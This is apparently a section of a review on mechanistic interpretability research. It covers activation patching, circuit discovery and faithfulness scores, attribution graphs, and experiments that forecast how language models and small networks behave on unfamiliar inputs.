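Given these findings, a high score in an automated evaluation doesn't show that the explanations were informative, and similar scores don't show that two explanations are equally good, because the simulator may not have used them. When the labels are hidden, a higher rank may only mean that a method's explanations reveal more about what the labels stand for. Comparing scores with and without explanations accounts for what the simulator could do on its own, but it doesn't distinguish explanations that help the simulator solve the task from those that reveal how the model works.

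Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and including their worthless explanation as a check. Hong and Roth's test of one model's reasoning on other models' answers would be a useful addition. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Much stronger models may use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task without explanations.

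People can take the same shortcut, since someone predicting whether a classifier will call a movie review positive can just read the review. Hong and Roth told their volunteers to predict the model's answer rather than give their own opinion, but that instruction is hard to enforce.

### How far the tests go beyond the explained examples

Most of these tests use inputs similar to the examples that people have already seen. Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted answers to edited versions of a question, and the simulators classified texts from the same collections as the explained ones. Good results would show that an explanation helps with similar inputs, but not that it helps when a model trained on balanced and nested brackets first receives ")(()", or when a customer applies for a loan with more debt than any previous applicant.

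Volunteers did worse than chance on the questions with changed assumptions, even though only one assumption had changed. This suggests that people have more trouble as the inputs become less familiar. But with so few volunteers and questions, the result could be peculiar to GPT-4 or to how Hong and Roth worded the follow-ups.

None of these experiments compares a contrastive explanation of an output with an account of the mechanism inside the model. Celar and Byrne compared two ways of citing an entry in the input. Poché and colleagues came closer, because some of their explanations used concepts extracted from the classifier's internal activity, while others rated the words of the input. The concepts gave the clearest improvements, but these were small, and the concepts were lists of words without an account of how the classifier combined them. The predictors were also language models, which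 brings its own problems.

The two kinds of explanation could be compared directly using the bracket networks. One group of people could study contrasts between strings like those used in training, while the other studied a description of the parts that count brackets for as long as they needed to understand it. Both groups would then predict what the network does with ")(()" and say how sure they are. If the description were complete, the second group should do better. Repeating the test with a description that leaves out part of the mechanism, as descriptions of large models usually do, would be more informative because it would show whether the second group became more accurate or only more confident.

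## Experiments on whether one mechanism covers many inputs

A description of a mechanism helps predict what a network will do with a new input only if the network uses the same mechanism on that input. Researchers have tested whether it does mostly on small, artificial language tasks. They use contrasts to find the mechanisms, and their choice of contrasts affects what they find.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

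The standard method is activation patching. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the sensible next word is "Mary". Researchers call the task of supplying this word indirect object identification. A second prompt is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the sensible next word is "John".

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. The researcher measures the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose this difference is 3.5 on the first prompt and −3.5 on the second (the figures are made up). The experiment then has three steps:

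1. Run the model on both prompts and record what every attention head outputs.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace one head's output with what that head produced on the second prompt.
3. Let the model recompute everything that depends on that head, and measure the difference again.

If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1, the head carries some of the information that made the model favor "Mary". Researchers can also copy in the other direction to see whether one activation from the first prompt is enough to make the model favor "Mary" on the second.

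The result is a contrastive explanation that cites an internal part. The model favored "Mary" rather than "John" partly because this head produced one output rather than another. As in Lipton's famine example, the explanation leaves out whatever the two cases share. Each prompt repeats a name, so this comparison would miss a head that only signals that some name is repeated. Wang, Variengien and colleagues avoided this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) by using comparison prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to".

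They studied GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, on prompts built from 15 sentence templates. The correct name outscored the other by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes it about 35 times as probable. Working backward from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads that identifies the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
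|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Previous token and induction | Together, do the same job by another route |
| S-inhibition | Use that position to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers stop working |

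The induction heads are the same kind that continue "zop mek dul fip zop", but here their output indicates a position. So even a well-understood part can serve a different function on another prompt.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name prompts. The difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. In a harder test, they switched off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the results. For some sets of heads, the results differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit was missing something. Researchers can easily miss parts of a circuit, such as the backup heads. When the team switched off all the name movers at once, the difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

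The 87% is also an average over many prompts, and a circuit can do well on average even if different prompts rely on different parts of it. Wang and colleagues found a possible problem when they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again. GPT-2 Small then favored "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra "Mary", which their analysis didn't cover.

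### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to explain one output at a time and look for what recurs. Anthropic researchers developed a method for this, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call an attribution graph. They first train a stand-in for the model's MLP layers, made of features that are mostly inactive at any given moment. For one prompt, they then correct the stand-in's errors and fix attention as it was in the original model, so that the combination reproduces the model's output exactly. The graph's edges show how much each active feature *s* contributes to each later feature *t*:

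$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a* is the first feature's activity and *w* is the connection's weight. If the activity is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the feature contributes 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found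 with a prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". This experiment again contrasts two prompts, but it intervenes on a group of features instead of a head.

By their own rough judgment, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Because the method takes attention as given, it explains induction poorly. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to it. For a request for malicious software, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, the graph consisted almost entirely of error corrections. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because the prompt was so unlike typical ones. If they are right, the method will tend to be least useful for unfamiliar inputs, where people most need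 help with prediction.

The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. To find such features, the researchers compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Features for being unable to answer were active for Batkin, but Jordan's familiar name suppressed them.

### Connections that hold across prompts

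An attribution graph covers one prompt, but part of each connection's weight is the same on every prompt. In principle, one could read off a general wiring diagram from these fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues found this difficult, because two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together. Such a connection has no effect in practice. Their remedy was to adjust the fixed weight *V* from feature *i* to feature *j* by how active the two tend to be together:

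$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many texts. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but also some important ones. For example, if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the adjustment would remove the connection between them. The fixed weights also leave out influences that pass through attention.

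The researchers had more success when they considered only features active on sums of two numbers below 100. For example, features for outputting a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and for "7 + 8".

The "6 + 9" feature is good evidence that one mechanism can serve very different inputs. Lindsey and colleagues first found it on the prompt "36+59=". It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted the year 1998.

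They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. A researcher could therefore report a lot of sharing or rather little, depending on which number they chose.

Such counts probably understate how much is shared, because the stand-in often divides one concept among several features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The model may have many ways of arriving at "during", or the stand-in may have split a single way among several features. Larger stand-ins had even narrower features, which suggests that splitting is at least part of the reason. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generality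 they find as a lower bound.

Other researchers have found shared mechanisms without using these features. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words related to cities when the model has to name a country's capital, whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. Earlier work cited in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found a shared circuit for digits and Spanish number words.

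### One task with several circuits

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) went back to the indirect object task and traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. They used 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names. None of their three models had a single circuit for the task, but the circuits fell into a few families of similar circuits.

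In GPT-2 Small, the families were separated mainly by whether the right answer was the first or the second of the two names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they were separated mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended only weakly to follow either the answer's position or the wording.

Franco and colleagues described the difference for GPT-2 Small. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, this mark can't identify it, and the model relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The same name mover outputs the answer in both cases, so a list of important heads would not show the difference. The descriptions of these signals call for some caution because another language model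 wrote them. In a statistical test, the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The grouping into families was weaker when the researchers compared only which heads and connections the circuits contained. It became clear in the most detailed comparison, when they also included which signal traveled along each connection.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used a more direct test. They found a circuit on one variant of a task and scored it on another. To score a circuit, they replaced the activity outside it with activity from a contrasting prompt and calculated

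$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where *m* is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and "nothing" means replacing the whole circuit too. With the made-up figures from before, the full model has 3.5 and "nothing" has −3.5. A circuit with 2.8 would then get 6.3/7 = 0.9.

They first showed that a good score doesn't mean there is only one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Anyone who treated the mixture as one task would have reported a single, fairly faithful circuit for it.

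They then made 32 variants of four tasks, for instance with more names, a different sentence structure or letters in place of names. Across three models this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
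| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise, so some failures may be small. Others were large, as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a circuit found on questions about the first object mentioned scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The 86 one-way cases are hard to interpret. In Llama, a circuit from a group of three-number sums also worked for two-number sums, but not the other way around. This is expected if the easier problem uses only part of a single mechanism. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are much better evidence of separate mechanisms.

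Rai and colleagues also tried to detect separate mechanisms without knowing which variant each prompt came from. They grouped prompts by which connections mattered for each one, then found a circuit for every group. The groups largely separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, this grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

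### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had five models copy a token from earlier in the text, as in "A B C D … A B C", where the answer is D, and varied only how common the tokens in the prompt were. For each model, they searched for a circuit three times at each of four levels of frequency and three times in a control condition. The resulting 75 circuits were largely interchangeable.

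The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency usually helped at the other frequencies too. In all but the smallest model, the core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. The search seems to have picked somewhat arbitrarily among many subsets of connections that would have worked.

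A test might find no difference because it is insensitive, so the researchers also trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. The same tests detected the difference in the six networks that demonstrably used separate parts for the two rules. But the tests compared only connections between whole components, so they could not have found differences like the one in GPT-2 Small, where the same name mover responds to different signals.

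These results conflict less with those of Rai and colleagues than they seem to. Copying is nearly the same task as continuing a repeated sequence, where all nine of Rai's pairs transferred in both directions. Using a rarer or more common word also seems much less likely to require a new method than changing the order of the names.

Some of the variation between circuits can be removed by not insisting on a decision about every part. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, search for a circuit many times, each time deleting a random selection of the examples. They include a part if nearly all the searches select it, exclude it if nearly all reject it, and otherwise leave it undecided. They prove, up to a chosen level of statistical confidence, that their decisions would survive any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

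$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here *p* is the probability of deleting each example, *τ* is the share of searches that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.95, *r* is 5. This is because a search omits all five changed examples with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the changes can affect at most 41% of searches. A part that more than 95% of searches had selected would still have a majority.

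The resulting circuits were smaller and often better. A circuit for recognizing African crocodiles kept a neuron that responded to teeth and dropped one that responded to birds. On pictures that differed systematically from the originals, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, since it covers only a few changes to the dataset. It also doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains only one mechanism. If half the examples used one mechanism and half another, most random selections would contain both kinds of example, and the search could keep returning the same mixture.

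### What faithfulness scores reward

Nearly all these comparisons involve running a circuit with the rest of the network disabled, and the results can depend on how researchers disable it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested twelve circuits from several model families. Repeated searches gave similar circuits, and all twelve scored at least 0.91 when the researchers patched in activations. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

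Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's apparent accuracy could also rise by 85 percentage points if they kept every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the connections in the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traces another problem, with scores for individual prompts, to dividing by small numbers. If the full model scores "Mary" only 0.1 higher than the alternative and the circuit scores it 0.3 higher, the circuit is off by 200% even though the two nearly agree. Some apparent differences between prompts therefore result only from this division.

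Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a standard faithfulness score at least ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task. The score measured how closely a circuit's probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. They then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts of the same kind. Among circuits found by four automated search methods, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

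This is partly unsurprising, because a tiny change in probability can reverse an answer when two options are nearly tied, so matching probabilities is a different goal from matching answers. But how the researchers disabled the rest of the network also mattered. In one experiment, they made small and large edits to a known circuit for a task about comparing years. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit it preferred was worse by an average of 1.2 percentage points. When they used zeros instead, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the average gap was 25.5 points.

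Geng and colleagues suggest that a circuit's parts receive unnatural inputs when the rest of the network is disabled, and that circuits that work well on such inputs score higher. They selected 100 persistent errors, and restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of them. This supports their explanation for those cases but doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Several mechanisms, or one described too finely

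When circuits differ between prompts, the model may have several mechanisms for one capacity, just as a nuclear power plant may have a main system and a backup. Or it may have one mechanism that researchers have described in too much detail, like someone who says a clock's mechanism changes whenever its hands move.

The second reading fits the copying experiments well and probably also explains some of the narrow features in attribution graphs. The first reading fits the indirect object task better. Four of the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred come from that task, and Franco and colleagues found an intelligible difference in how GPT-2 Small identifies the answer. These two findings are more convincing together than either is alone, since a transfer score can be low because of how researchers disabled the rest of the network.

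A broad enough description can always hide the differences. "Find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other" fits every prompt in the indirect object task but explains almost nothing about how the model does it, much as "it multiplies" fits both of Cummins's machines. A useful test for prediction is whether the same change would hurt performance on both kinds of prompt. If GPT-2 Small relies on detecting the second item in a pair, then rewriting "Jack and Kelly went to the garden" as "Jack went to the garden with Kelly" should hurt performance more when the answer is the second name than when it is the first.

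## Experiments that predict a network's behavior on unseen inputs

The forecast about Jack and Kelly follows from a description of GPT-2 Small's circuit, and checking it would take an afternoon. As Li and colleagues point out, interpretability researchers rarely test a description by predicting the model's output for a new kind of input. They usually predict the effect of an intervention inside the model.

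### Two early cases from image models

Kästner and Crook's two examples come from work by OpenAI researchers around 2021. The image model InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. The researchers worked out from the weights how earlier layers build curves from short line segments, then wrote the weights for replacement neurons by hand. The handmade neurons responded to curves much as the trained ones did.

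This was a demanding test of the description, since a copy based on a wrong description would probably have failed. But the description could only help someone predict how those neurons respond to a new drawing, not whether the whole network would label the drawing a snail or a spring.

The other model, CLIP, learned from pictures paired with captions. Some of its neurons respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This mistake is easy to understand given that an object and its written name can produce the same activity in these neurons.

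However, explaining a mistake is easier than predicting it. Anyone can try labels without knowing about the neurons, so this case would count as a prediction only if the researchers had expected the label to work before they tried it. Kästner and Crook present the case only as an explanation, which is the safest way to classify it.

### An illusion designed from attention patterns

In a later case, the forecast clearly came first. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed maximum line width. To continue such text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. This requires counting characters, although the model receives tokens that aren't labeled with their lengths.

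Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines and attend strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below that width. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. In the main example, the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

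The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. When Gurnee and colleagues examined other kinds of text, they found that in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the marker "@@" instead. It can be useful to start counting from the marker in a diff, but the researchers suspected that the marker would disturb the count in ordinary prose. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

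They tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether just any odd pair would do this. With most pairs, a line break remained the most likely continuation. The few pairs that had a large effect mostly looked like code or separators, such as ">>", and the effect tended to be larger when a pair drew more of the heads' attention. The illusion also worked when the prompt asked which of two lines was shorter.

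The contrastive explanation "The model broke the line rather than writing 'aluminum' because too little space was left" is correct, but it gives no reason to try "@@". Still, the experiment confirmed only one prediction about one model. The researchers found the other disruptive pairs by trying them, and they had already seen the heads attend to "@@" in diffs.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download. Gemma-2-9B predicted about 78% of line breaks correctly, and the GPT-2 models at most 20%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-410m reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 20%. In most of the stronger models, a simple probe could recover the position in the line from internal activity. But T-Tech did not test the illusion, so the evidence for it still comes from a single model.

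### Forecasting which bracket rule a network follows

Li and colleagues made forecasts for 270 small networks. They trained the networks on bracket strings for which the counting rule and the nesting rule give the same answer. The networks had one, two or three layers, and also differed in number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training examples and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All 270 learned to classify at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

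The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 improperly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to the nesting rule. Another 18 judged the strings by their first bracket. Many of the rest were in between.

To forecast this behavior, Li and colleagues used only attention on familiar strings. A network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how much attention each head pays from there to each earlier bracket. They call a bracket a violation if, counting up to and including it, there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. A head is hierarchical if its attention separates violations from the other brackets. More exactly, there must be some threshold *t* such that the attention *a*(*j*) to bracket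 *j* satisfies

$$a(j) \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad o(j) < c(j)$$

or else exactly when *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*). The threshold can differ from string to string, but the separation must hold on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of bracket.

Nearly all these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last bracket is one, and otherwise to the brackets that are not violations. The string `())(((` shows the difference:

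| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention of a violation-detecting head | low | low | high | low | low | low |
| Attention of a sign-matching head | high | high | low | high | high | high |

Both rules reject this string because it has too many opening brackets, so a network can reject it without detecting the violation at position 3. If a head detects that violation anyway, this suggests that the network has learned something about nesting.

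The suggestion was usually right. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the deeper networks that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with two others. One used general statistics about attention, such as how concentrated it was. The other used only the network's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay. The scores below are AUROC values, each giving the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5.

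| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who already knew how similar networks had behaved could therefore forecast best without examining the network's internals. Examining them helped when the settings were new. New settings are the more realistic case for a large commercial model, because its developer doesn't train dozens of copies to see how they behave. But without those copies, a researcher would also find it hard to learn which internal patterns to trust.

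### A second test on English questions

The second experiment used 79 networks that turn statements into yes-or-no questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training data, the two were always the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

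The networks differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Li and colleagues searched the first three layers for a head that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. The head had to do this in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 networks.

About 76% of those 59 networks favored the main clause's auxiliary on the unfamiliar sentences, and this group made up 85% of all the networks that did. These figures imply that roughly 53 of the 79 networks favored that auxiliary, including about 8 of the 20 without such a head. Knowing whether a network has the head is therefore useful, since the rate was about 76% with it and 40% without it. But anyone who predicted the grammatical rule for every network would have been right about two-thirds of the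 time.

### Why removing a predictive pattern can strengthen the rule

If a hierarchical head makes a network follow the nesting rule, removing the head's attention pattern should make the network follow the rule less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer improperly nested strings, as expected. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, even though the presence of either type of head predicted about equally well that a network would follow the rule. Changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

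The design of the test strings may explain this. They all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the other brackets and largely ignores the violations, which show that the string should be rejected. Spreading the attention evenly gives the violations more weight. Earlier work had shown that evenly spread attention is enough to check whether brackets are balanced, so a network can still apply the nesting rule after this change.

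This explanation is plausible but untested. It fits one conjecture by Li and colleagues, that sign-matching heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Their other conjecture is that the heads are by-products of learning the nesting rule. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers but made these heads more common.

In the English networks, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns changed the preference for the main clause's auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average. The reversal in the bracket networks is therefore not general, but the predicted behavior did not depend on the predictive pattern in the English networks either.

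Evening out attention in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on unfamiliar strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a network contains backup parts that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. The correlation may be low partly because most effects on familiar strings were tiny, which leaves little variation to compare.

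A researcher who switches off a part and sees no change on familiar inputs can't conclude that the part will be unimportant on unfamiliar ones. The heads' own behavior can change too, as it did for a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, which consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones.

### Forecasting whether a model's answer is correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers from one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were correct.

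They first had to find where the model represents the intermediate results of a task. Activation patching normally copies the whole output of a part from one run to another. Huang and colleagues copied only the portion of the activity that lies along certain directions, which a training procedure had selected. If *h* is the list of numbers at some position in the model, the new list is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

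The "base" is the run that receives the copied values, the "source" is the run that supplies them, and *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. With two numbers instead of thousands, if the base has (3, 1), the source has (−2, 5) and the chosen direction is the first number, the new list is (−2, 1). The procedure adjusts the directions, using pairs of inputs that the model answered correctly, until copying has the effect that the researchers' account of the mechanism predicts.

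Each pair is a contrast, as in ordinary activation patching. Huang and colleagues used about 10,000 of these contrasts per task to find their mechanisms.

Their best forecasting method is counterfactual simulation. In the indirect object task, the important intermediate result is whether the answer is the first or the second of the two names. Suppose a new sentence has Chinese names, and the model answers with the second one. The researchers copy the relevant activity into a run on a familiar sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model would normally answer "Mary", but if the copied activity clearly encodes "second name", it should now answer "John". They repeat this with several familiar sentences. If the model switches to the second name in nine out of ten, the new answer gets a score of 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute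 the intermediate result properly for the new sentence, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

They compared this with two simpler approaches. One was a confidence score, based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other was a correctness probe, a classifier trained on internal activity from right and wrong answers, whether or not the model uses that activity.

Huang and colleagues tried five tasks and changed each in two ways that should not affect the correct answer. They chose changes that made the model less accurate, by between 1 and 27 percentage points. Half of the test answers were right and half were wrong, and an AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Seven of the ten settings show how much the results varied:

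| Task | What changed | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Name the country a city is in | Prompt format in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 |
| Name the country a city is in | Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.739 |
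| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Obey an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| Obey an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.772 | 0.739 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. On average, it improved the AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

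Confidence scores did about as well as counterfactual simulation in some cases, such as the city task when the change was mild. With two worked examples from Vietnam, the model was almost as accurate as usual, and both methods scored 0.93. Confidence was least reliable where the model made the most mistakes. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

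Confidence scores also did comparatively well on the exam questions, slightly beating counterfactual simulation when nothing had changed. Huang and colleagues think this is because they knew only part of the mechanism. The questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format. The part they knew concerns which option the model picks, not how it works out the algebra. Confidence is also easier to measure when the answer is a single letter rather than a longer text.

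The researchers predicted only whether the model's answer was right. They already had the answer itself, because they had to run the model on every new input to get the activity they copied. Such forecasts are useful when answers are hard to check, but they don't give advance warning about a kind of input that nobody has thought of. The researchers also needed an account of the mechanism before they started.

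### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues predicted behavior from attention patterns that did not help produce it, while Huang and colleagues found that the most reliable predictors were those with a causal role. Both findings can be right because the two studies predicted different things.

Li and colleagues asked which networks would follow a rule. To help predict this, a pattern only has to occur mainly in networks that have learned the rule. They cite an example from genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change how painkillers affect them, but hair color could still help a doctor predict their response. A sign-matching head may likewise be informative as a trace of something else the network learned.

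Huang and colleagues asked which of a single model's answers would be correct. All the answers came from the same weights, so the presence of a particular component could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Correctness depended on whether the model had successfully carried out the relevant steps for each answer. Activity that plays no part in those steps may correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs but stop doing so when the wording changes.

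Even in their study, a causal role wasn't enough for good prediction. Some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but was a poor sign of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. A step can be necessary for the answer without being where the error arises, so a forecaster also needs to know where the mechanism is likely to fail. Steel's toxicologists used this kind of knowledge when they compared the stage at which rats and mice differ.

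A correlation can disappear in a new population, and the hierarchical-head forecast became less accurate when the training settings were unfamiliar. Knowing why the heads accompany the nesting rule would help researchers judge when to expect such failures.

### Later tests and larger models

The original experiments provide little evidence about larger models. Huang and colleagues also tried counterfactual simulation on a 13-billion-parameter model, but only with familiar inputs. It scored 0.88 on the city task, compared with 0.65 for the best confidence score. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because that would have required too much computation.

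Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted the method to code and to two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered yes or no to whether a program was correct. The researchers tried to predict when this answer was right. They developed their predictors on one programming language or collection of problems and tested them on another.

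The results were mixed. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used only the directions with a causal role was the best predictor when the language changed. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than the model's confidence achieved, and on average 0.04 higher than the best method that ignored causal roles. No method stood out for gpt-oss, and none worked reliably across the two collections of problems. The advantage came from the learned directions, not from copying activity between runs, which had been the most successful method in the earlier study.

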